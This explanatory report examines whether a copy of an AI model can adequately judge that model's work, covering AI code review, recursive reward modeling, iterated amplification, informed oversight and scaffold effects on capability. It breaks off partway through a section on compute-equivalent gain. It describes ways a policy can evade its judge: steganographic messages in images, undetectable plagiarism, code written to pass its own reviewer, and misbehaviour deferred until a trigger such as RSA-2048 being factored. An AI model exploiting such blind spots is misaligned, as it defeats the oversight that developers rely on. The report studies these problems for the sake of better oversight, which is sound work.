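# When an AI evaluator has less compute, search, tools or context than the system it judges

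## How AI systems judge other AI systems, and why a copy is thought to be good enough

Developers increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another, mainly because models now write far more than people have time to read carefully. During training, the checker scores a model's outputs, and those scores shape the next version of the model. After release, the checker reviews code, answers or planned actions before anyone relies on them. When the AI checker assists a human evaluator, researchers call this scalable oversight or, as in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), amplified oversight.

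The checker is often a copy of the system it checks. A copy seems a safe choice because it should be about as capable as the original and improve whenever the original does. But the original may have reasoned for longer, made many attempts and kept the best, used tools, or worked through a long history that the copy never receives. How much each of these advantages weakens the copy as a judge has to be measured.

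### A code change and its reviewer

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model with permission to edit files and run commands, to fix a login error. The agent reads a few dozen files, tries a fix that fails the tests, and tries another. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone should review before it is added. A second run of the same model reads the proposed change and comments on it or approves it.

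The run that wrote the fix is the *policy*, the AI system whose outputs or actions are being judged. The run that reviews it is the *evaluator*, or judge. Both use the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that define a model. Most other things about the two runs can differ, including their *inference compute*, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation, so an hour of reading and retrying uses much more inference compute than a quick review.

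The model's *scaffold* is the software around it, which supplies tools and memory and can start repeated attempts or helper copies. In *best-of-n*, the scaffold has the model write n fixes and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's *context* is everything it can read while producing one output, up to a limit called the context window. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's run, including its reasoning, its actions and the results it saw. Anthropic also calls this a transcript or a trace.

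The two-run arrangement is already routine at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that it also reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more elaborate scaffold that the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, a further step tries to filter out false positives, and a human still decides whether to approve the change. Developers can also start a review from their current session. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, that review runs in the background with its own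 context window.

Outside these companies, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests in GitHub data from January 2024 to April 2026. They found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%), and on 208,145 the same product was both author and reviewer. These same-product cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. The author and reviewer may still have different weights, however, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that their categories do not necessarily follow the boundaries between underlying models.

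*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Of the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.63% and humans alone reviewed 8.08%. Some people will have read a change without commenting, so these figures probably understate human involvement.

What a reviewer contributes is a *critique*, a statement that names a specific flaw in an output. Two error rates describe how well an evaluator does. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags as flawed. Lowering one usually raises the other, and where a deployed reviewer sits between them is partly a choice. Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using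 a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment averts. The other two costs are the time a person spends checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm. A clean review from a tool tuned this way can mean either that the tool found no bug or that it found a possible bug that fell below the threshold for posting set by its instructions.

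### Recursive reward modeling

The idea of using related models to help judge a model predates coding agents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a folded protein or a new gene released into an ecosystem. It builds on reward modeling. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model (the reward model) learns from that feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score highly on the reward model. This method fails when the user cannot tell good results from bad ones.

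Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way to train agents on tasks that are too hard for the user to judge directly. The user first trains an agent, A(1), on tasks simple enough to judge without help. At step k, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate what the next agent, A(k), has done, and the user trains A(k) with this better-informed feedback. A(k−1) can help by summarising large amounts of data, supplying background information, interpreting the internals of A(k), or solving smaller problems that the user has separated out.

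Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A user who wanted to reward good novels would have to read every one in full, which is slow and expensive. So an assistant extracts the plotline, checks spelling and grammar, summarises how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues call each of these jobs strictly simpler than writing a novel, since it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. Most educated people could do them. But summarising the plot requires reading the whole book, so even this assistant needs access to the full text. The list of jobs also has to be complete, because training can push any unchecked aspect of the novel in any direction.

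In the version with numbered steps, A(k−1) is a different agent from A(k), with a simpler task in a narrower domain. Leike and colleagues chose that version for clarity and suggested that in practice it might make more sense to train the agents jointly. The agents might then share parameters or "even be copies of the same agent" in different roles. Hubinger presented the scheme with a single model at successive time steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), but noted that separate models would also fit. A true copy has the same weights as the agent it helps, which is a large part of its appeal.

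The scheme explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues leave "easier" fairly open. It could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it could have a more formal meaning from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Their example is finding a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find one, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

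In logical notation, the basic case is ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether x satisfies the condition φ. With one assistant it becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where A(2) proposes x, A(1) responds with a behaviour y, and the user uses y to help evaluate x. Each further level of recursion adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for all", which widens the class of problems covered. The analogy assumes that the checker has the whole graph and the whole trip. A checker with only half the trip could not confirm it, even if the full check needed little computation.

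Leike and colleagues also make an exception for tasks where the only output is "yes" or "no", since judging the answer may be no easier than working it out. They expect judging to become easier again once the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Five years later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) applied the same assumption to software. One language model writes a code base, another points out a possible bug, and a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. But the person has nothing to confirm when the second model misses a bug, and Leike says that evaluation is easier here if that model is perfect at finding the bugs. The person can therefore limit false alarms, but the false acceptance rate depends mostly on the second model.

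### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method, iterated amplification, in which the overseer is meant to have more resources than the agent. A human receives a question, picks out a useful subquestion and passes it to a copy of the agent. After a fixed number of rounds, the human combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The agent then learns to predict, on its own, the answer that the human and the copies would have produced together.

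At the start X answers at random and the human does all the work. Once X has learned some simple answers, the team can combine them into slightly harder ones, which X learns next. At each point the team should be "modestly smarter" than X alone, though it needs extra computation for every training question. This requires that several copies of X working together can do better than one. The paper's experiments are only weak evidence for that on hard real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and a hand-written program in place of the human.

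Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, and Hubinger shows how one maps onto the other. He writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M, so the "user" who judges the model M(2) is Amp(M(1)). But the two 2018 papers differ on what gives the overseer its advantage. Leike and colleagues rely mostly on the assistant having a simpler task, and they set no ratio between the assistant's computation and the agent's. Christiano and colleagues give the overseer many calls to the model for each question that X must answer alone.

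The overseer has that surplus only over X working alone. If a developer later runs X in a scaffold, with long reasoning and repeated attempts, the overseer needs a bigger team to stay ahead. Hubinger saw a similar problem in the model's weights. When M learns by imitating Amp(M), the overseer is always at least as strong as the targets M imitates, but M can still become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compressed way to do what they do.

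### The argument from copying

These ideas lead easily to the view that a copy of the policy is good enough to judge it. Trębacz and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, because the Codex generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, they "expect their raw intelligence to increase in parallel over time".

1. The assistant has the policy's weights.
2. Equal weights give equal capability. **(The premise under test.)**
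3. Judging an output is no harder than producing it.
4. The assistant applies its capability to judging.
5. So evaluation with the assistant's help keeps pace with the policy.

Premise 1 is true of a real copy by definition. Premise 4 could well be false. Trębacz worries that a model might learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer, and Leike that an assistant might learn to exploit situations in which nobody can check it. Both worries concern what a judge is disposed to do. Even if premise 4 is true, the argument must still establish what the judge is able to do, and for that it relies mostly on premise 2.

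Premise 2 is true if it means only that two runs with the same weights, context and settings draw their outputs from the same distribution, so neither has an advantage. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the judge as actually run is as capable as the policy was when it produced the work. Equal weights alone do not guarantee this.

One part of premise 3 also needs testing, namely the size of the *generation-verification gap*, which is the difference in difficulty, or in measured success, between producing a correct output and recognising one. When both sides have equal resources, the gap plausibly favours the judge on many tasks, but on some it does not. If judging is much easier than producing, a judge with a fraction of the policy's resources may still do well, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that verifying code can take fewer resources than writing it. The conclusion can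 then hold even if premise 2 fails, as long as the judge's shortfall is smaller than the gap.

Four kinds of difference between the two runs can produce such a shortfall.

- **Length of reasoning.** The policy may have worked through a problem at length before answering, while the judge has to reach a verdict after a short look.
- **Number of attempts.** The policy's output may be the best-scoring of many, while the judge gets a single try at finding what is wrong with it.
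- **Tools and sources.** The policy may have run code, searched the web or read documents that the judge cannot run, search or open.
- **Context and history.** The policy may have acted on instructions and results built up over a long run, of which the judge receives only the final output or a summary.

A developer can remove all four through *matched evaluation*, giving the evaluator at least the inference compute, tools and context that the policy had. Checking the work then takes at least as much compute as doing it.

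## How a policy can know things about its own output that an equally able judge does not

A judge as able as the policy, or even abler, may be unable to tell the policy's good work from its bad, because the policy may have noticed something while producing the output that the judge never considers. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, raised this problem in February 2016 under the name *adequate oversight*, and researchers now usually call it *informed oversight*. It matters for the argument from copying because two runs of one model can be equally able and still have considered different things.

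### Discoveries made while choosing

Christiano's argument starts with ideal reasoners, who immediately draw every conclusion that their information supports. Suppose the judge has all the policy's information and some more. Write U(y) for how good an output y really is, P for the policy's information and J for the judge's. The judge's score for y is its best estimate, S(y) = E[U(y) | J]. Because J includes everything in P, the laws of probability give

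E[S(y) | P] = E[U(y) | P]

The left side is the score that the policy expects, and the right side is how good the policy expects the output to be. A policy that maximizes its expected score will therefore choose the output that it believes is best. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an Arbital wiki article, expresses the same condition by requiring the score to be an "efficient" estimate relative to the policy, meaning that the policy cannot predict in which direction the score is wrong.

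Real reasoners do not draw every conclusion at once. Anyone who knows the number 8,633 has all the information needed to find its two prime factors, but finding them takes some work. Someone who made the number by multiplying 89 and 97 already knows them. For a number with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors, but a person who made it by multiplying two primes would still know them. So a judge can start with more information than the policy and still lack a conclusion that the policy reached along the way.

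Choosing its own output gives the policy a large advantage over an equally able judge. Suppose a library holds a million books, and the policy and the judge have each read a thousand of them, picked at random. If a stranger copies an essay from a random book, each has a one in a thousand chance of recognising it. But if the policy copies the essay, it uses a book it has read, so it knows the source, while the judge's chance is still one in a thousand. Reading ten times as many books would raise the judge's chance only to one in a hundred.

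Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter also uses plagiarism to explain the problem. An agent is supposed to write original literature, but its overseer cannot search every book. If copied work reads better than original work and the judge rarely spots it, training will reward copying, even if the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Two outputs that a stronger judge cannot check

jessicat gives an example based on Sudoku, the puzzle in which every row, column and block of a grid must contain each number once. The policy should output a partial solution that can be extended to a full one. It solves the whole puzzle and shows only some of the cells. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but this does not help much if the puzzle has many solutions, since most of them will disagree with the cells on show. The policy could use any solution it happened to find, whereas the judge has to find one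 that fits the policy's choice. (A computer solves an ordinary nine-by-nine grid almost instantly, so the example needs a much larger grid.)

The other example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a string of almost any length into 256 bits, and a small change to the input produces an output that looks unrelated. A laptop can compute the output in far less than a second, but no known method of finding an input from the output alone is much better than trying one input after another. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but years of attempts to reverse SHA-256 have failed.

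Call the function O. The policy's task is to output a string y that equals O(111x), where 111x is the digits 111 followed by some string x. The policy can do this by picking an x and computing O once. The judge sees only y. If x is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The judge therefore has to give a genuine output and a random string the same score, so the scores give the policy no incentive to do the task properly.

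In these cases, checking the output alone is harder than producing it, the reverse of what recursive reward modeling assumes. But jessicat chose SHA-256 because it resists search, and most flaws in essays or code are not concealed by anything like it. The examples show that no fixed lead in ability is always enough for a judge, but how often ordinary work is harder to check than to produce is an empirical question.

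### Claims with and without a short proof

The policy can easily fix both problems by giving the judge the missing information. With the full Sudoku grid, the judge only has to check the rows, columns and blocks and compare the cells. With x, it computes O(111x) once and checks whether the result is y. A judge can refuse to reward any output that comes without this evidence, and an honest policy can always supply it.

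jessicat pairs these with examples where the policy should *avoid* something. In one, it should draw pictures of cats that contain no steganographic message, meaning a message hidden inside something innocent, for instance in tiny changes to the brightness of some pixels. In the other, it should output a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x, which it can do by picking a string at random.

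A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* explained why these are harder. An honest policy has no short proof that its string is clean, because it would have to rule out every x. A cheating policy could prove that its string is bad by revealing the x it used, so it withholds x. In both cases the judge receives a string and no x.

| What the policy should output | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
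|---|---|---|
| Part of a valid Sudoku solution | The full grid | None in general |
| A string equal to O(111x) for some x | x | None known |
| A string not equal to O(111x) for any short x | None known | x |
| A cat picture with no hidden message | None in general | The message and how to extract it |

In logical notation, the claim in the second row is ∃x O(111x) = y, which a single x can prove. The claim in the third row is ∀x O(111x) ≠ y, which a single x can refute but not prove. The claim that a code change is correct is usually closer to those in the bottom half of the table. An input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but for most programs there is no comparably short proof that they have none.

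The commenter expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and recast the problem as how to elicit the negative ones. One proposal is debate, in which a second model tries to expose the flaw. Formal proof can sometimes supply the missing positive evidence. But a second copy of the policy has no special access to x either, and if it did not help choose the string, it faces the same search as the judge.

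jessicat considered making the policy choose its string in a provably random way, which would settle the third row. The judge could supply the random digits itself, for example. But this does not seem to carry over to other tasks, since nobody wants a random novel or a random code change.

### Refusing what the judge does not understand

A judge could give a low score to anything it cannot follow. Christiano discussed this option in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, using the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they do not understand it. But by refusing, he said, they would be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

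The loss will probably continue even if a stronger judge later understands the design, because by then the policy will probably be stronger too, with new ideas that work for reasons the new judge cannot follow. The policy could also attach an explanation to each proposal. This helps when the judge can check the explanation, as with the Sudoku grid. Otherwise the policy is rewarded for being convincing, and it can give a convincing explanation for a harmful plan.

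Refusal also works only when the judge can detect that it is missing something. A cat picture with a hidden message looks like any other cat picture, so nothing about it would prompt the judge to refuse. Similarly, when judging an agent that defends a computer network, the judge may see every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise which sequence is an attack.

A less strict judge could accept a method it does not understand if the method has a good record. This is reasonable when the new outputs are like those whose results the judge has already checked. Otherwise, the record is much weaker evidence, because a method that is right only where someone can check it would have the same record.

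### Rare checks and payment for explanations

William Saunders wrote two replies that try to change the policy's incentives without giving the judge all of its knowledge. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on rare detection and large penalties. In his version of the library, the judge compares the essay with a random selection of books and punishes the policy if it finds the source. Let p be the chance of detection, g what the policy gains if it gets away with copying, and F the penalty. Copying does not pay when

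(1 − p)g − pF < 0, which means F > g(1 − p)/p

With p at one in a thousand, the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain.

Penalties this large make the judge's mistakes very harmful. If the judge also wrongly accuses one honest essay in a thousand, an honest essay of the same quality earns nothing on average either. Saunders describes a related problem with a policy that tries to avoid copying by accident. It may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even when the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable, because there are fewer books it could be caught copying. It may also prefer outputs whose flaws, if they have any, are hard to detect.

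His scheme assumes that the policy correctly understands the penalty, which is doubtful if p is tiny. In the one-way example, a random guess at x succeeds about once in 10³⁸ tries. A policy that learns from experience would never encounter the penalty.

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* instead builds on Christiano's suggestion to reward the policy both for its output and for an informative explanation of that output. But an honest explanation may lower the output's score. When it does, the policy earns more reward by choosing outputs that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good, or by choosing outputs that look good and withholding the explanation.

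Saunders's remedy is to have the judge score the output before reading the accompanying explanation, but using all earlier explanations. The judge rewards an explanation only if it contains something new. A policy that finds a trick then does best to use it and explain it in the same attempt, because both earn a high score. If it tries the trick again, the judge recognises it and rewards neither the output nor the explanation. The policy gains nothing by holding back in one attempt to do better in another, because training treats each attempt as a separate episode.

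This works only if an explanation helps the judge with other outputs. An explanation of how a message was hidden in one picture may help it search the next, but learning the x behind one string does not help it find the x behind another. Saunders also expects the policy to be harder to train, since each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. He notes that the policy may learn to use a trick well before it can explain it, and the judge would be fooled in the meantime.

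### Knowing what the policy knows

A more direct reply is to show the judge the policy's reasoning as well as its output. In the examples above, that reasoning would contain the full Sudoku grid, or x, or the hidden message. This helps only if the judge can tell what the reasoning steps mean. jessicat's reservation is that the judge must then understand something about how the policy thinks, and she wanted a solution that assumed less.

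Christiano's later work makes the requirement more exact. The judge should know whatever the policy knows about how good the output is, but it need not be smarter than the policy in every way. The Alignment Newsletter summarises why he thinks this would be enough. Suppose the judge gives each action a reward equal to its estimate of the action's value, and the policy always takes the action with the higher reward. If the policy takes action a₁ over a₂, the judge must believe a₁ is better. If we trust the judge's beliefs over the policy's and our own, we should believe this too. The argument sets aside situations unlike those in training, where the policy might no longer choose the action the judge would reward.

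Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines this kind of trust as *epistemic dominance*. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the judge's and E₂ for the policy's. The judge dominates the policy, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Suppose we learn that the judge puts the probability that a code change is safe at 95% and the policy puts it at 20%. If the judge dominates the policy, our own estimate should still be 95%. If learning the policy's figure would lower our estimate, we think it reflects something that the judge has missed.

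This condition concerns what we have reason to expect, so a judge can meet it and still be wrong. It also requires a way to say what the policy believes. Asking the policy is not enough, because it may not answer honestly. Christiano therefore requires the judge to dominate the beliefs that *any* reasonable procedure would attribute to the policy, including procedures that work backwards from its behaviour. For instance, one might infer from a chess program's move that it expects a certain line of play to lose. A procedure is unreasonable if it works out the answer itself and then credits the policy with knowing it, as it would if it concluded that a program that prints "yes" to every question knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

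He calls a family of judges *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the family contains a judge that dominates that computation. He wants this judge to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it judges. In a reply to a comment, he said the judge should have a budget of kn when the system it judges has a budget of n, where k is a constant greater than 1. In the practical version, the judge can also use the computation as a hint, by inspecting a transcript of it or by sharing weights and internal activity with it during training. In the one-way example, multiplying the judge's budget by any realistic k achieves almost nothing without the hint, but with it the judge can read off x.

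Christiano thought some kinds of reasoning would be easier for a judge to dominate than others. If the policy reasons by deduction from stated premises, the judge can follow each step and check how well the premises fit past data. If the policy simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it, the judge has to work out which facts about atoms are facts about Alice and Bob. The hardest case Christiano describes in detail is a procedure that forecasts the stock market by solving an optimisation problem over a large matrix. The judge can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it is much harder to learn what the rest of the matrix implies about the world, or whether to trust it.

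The definition sets a standard but gives no method for meeting it. Christiano called it preliminary, and he did not think any of the practical schemes he listed would plausibly meet it without further mechanisms. Shah found informed oversight the most convincing use of the idea, because the difficulty there is that the overseer does not know everything the agent knows. But even a judge that met the standard could miss future misbehaviour. The Alignment Newsletter describes a policy that behaves well until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. During training, the policy cannot really be said to know that it will misbehave, so there may be no such knowledge for the judge to gain.

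### Memory from training

Training can also leave the policy with a kind of memory that its judge lacks. Each score changes the policy's weights, so over time they reflect what worked in many earlier attempts. A judge whose weights stay fixed starts with the same knowledge every time. Even if it were given the old training data, it might miss some of the patterns that training built into the policy.

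A judge that shares the policy's current weights also has this memory, which gives it an advantage over an older or separately trained model. In December 2022, Christiano discussed such an arrangement with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, in which one part of a model proposes plans and another part supervises them. Both parts receive the same data, and if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also sees the result. Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge complex and dangerous plans unlike any in its training. Christiano asked what would allow the planner to cope with such plans but not the supervisor, and he did not think Alfour's answers explained the difference.

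But Christiano did not assume that sharing the weights would be enough. He told Alfour that his own research concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands something about the world, or about a plan's consequences, but the supervisor does not use that understanding when it answers questions.

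## Why the same weights can have very different capability

Sharing weights can leave a judge short in a more ordinary way too. The weights determine how a model turns what it has read into the next token, but its success on most tasks also depends on its reasoning, attempts, tools and context. For a given kind of task, write the policy's chance of producing a correct output as

f(w, r, n, T, c)

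Here w stands for the weights, r for the reasoning tokens that the model writes before it answers, n for the number of attempts, T for its tools, and c for its context, including any memory that it carries from one step to the next. Judging is a different task, so the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict needs its own function:

g(w, r′, n′, T′, c′)

If the evaluator is the same model as the system it judges, only the weights, w, are guaranteed to match. The premise that equal weights give equal capability therefore holds only if the other four inputs also match or hardly matter. A scaffold works by setting those four inputs, so it doesn't count as a sixth. Anthropic takes a similar view when it writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness (another word for the scaffold) and the model together.

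### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The board game Go provides an unusually clean measurement of how capability can vary at fixed weights. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play the most probable move, or it can search by simulating promising lines of play, using the network to assess the resulting positions, and choosing the move that its simulations tried most often.

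In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search. The network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same weights reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

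On this scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. The two ways of playing are 2,130 points apart. Taken literally, that implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1, though nobody played enough games to check this.

AlphaGo Zero's network was trained partly to predict which moves the search would choose, but after 40 days of training, the search still chose much better moves than the network did alone. If the network had to judge the search's moves without searching itself, it would probably mark down many of the moves on which they differed, and it would usually be wrong. But Go suits search unusually well, because the rules let a program simulate any line of play exactly. A language model deciding how to fix a login error has no such simulator, so extra computation may not help it as much.

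### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest well-documented capability gap for a current model comes from context. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, its organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
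|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the only thoughts it carries forward are the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which summarises the conversation when it grows long.

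ARC Prize treats only the Standard score as a like-for-like comparison between models, because models from every provider get the same minimal interface. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the context management its own provider designed for it. The two scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's adapter score of 99.9% circulated next to a Standard score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, including in TNW's own coverage.

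Raising the reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the adapter, partly because the adapter scores were already near 100%. The value of one input therefore depends on the others. If judging these games were like playing them, a judge with the full history and hardly any reasoning would do nearly as well as the policy, while a judge with maximum reasoning and only some notes would do much worse. The cheapest Standard run also cost more than the most expensive adapter run, so withholding context did not save money.

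OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction enabled, using about a sixth of the output tokens. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game anew at each move. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point the same way. A reviewer that sees a finished code change without the reasoning behind it is in a similar position to the model in the official harness.

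### How much of the gain is just more tokens

Anthropic's research feature changes several inputs at once. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context window, and report back. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

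Better weights probably don't explain the multi-agent system's 90.2% gain, because the single agent and the lead agent were both Claude Opus 4, and the subagents were the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Greater token use is a likelier explanation. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. These correlations come from one search benchmark and do not show that tokens caused 80% of the gain. Weights still mattered, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

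If multi-agent systems do better mainly because they use more tokens, a single agent with an equal budget should catch up, and it often does. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems. *PACE* (2026) pools 360 comparisons between multi-agent systems and single agents that could also sample repeatedly. The multi-agent systems trailed by about 5 points on average (about 4 without one large study) and led in 24% of cases. Multi-agent systems do better when the single agent has few thinking tokens. In Tran and Kiela's data, they led by 7.7 points with 100 thinking tokens and trailed from 500 upward.

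*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) does find small gains from using multiple agents on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. At comparable compute, debate between agents beat taking the most common of one agent's answers by 1.3 points, and a layered mixture of agents beat it by 2.7. These differences are much smaller than those from changing the budget or the context, so a judge with a similar budget and the same information can probably do without the policy's exact arrangement of agents.

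### Exchanging one complete scaffold for another

Measurements of coding agents from 2026 seem at first to show that scaffolds, also called harnesses, matter little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%. Where they had enough data to bound the difference between two harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 points, although costs differed by up to 3 to 4 times.

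There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hardest tasks.

Other tests of coding agents also found that changing the scaffold had little effect on scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scaffolds differed 40-fold in tokens used per solved task, but by at most 8 percentage points in pass rate. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so the data did not show which was better. With GPT-5, Codex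 beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples.

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by up to 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Some of this gap may come from the tools, because the baseline scaffold had different ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when xAI's own scaffold replaced a public one. However, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across benchmarks, the range between models is 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

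Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study varied. All three of Liu and Han's harnesses let the model explore the repository, edit files and work through many steps, with the same cap on steps. Exchanging one for another changes how the model uses its resources much more than which resources it has. The result says little about a reviewer that gets only the proposed change and a single pass. It does warn against assuming that every missing resource matters, however. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks even without the shell, the tool that runs commands. (With so few tasks, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.)

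Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models need their scaffolds less, which would make a bare copy a better judge as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) offers some support. On coding issues, reported scores for the older GPT-4o range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But that narrower range combines two models, and Starace, who had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds, did not find this. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds.

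### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on one benchmark may be worth much more than five on another, so these gaps are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on its own and p* in a scaffold. Let C′ be the training compute that a model would need to score p* without the scaffold. Then

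compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

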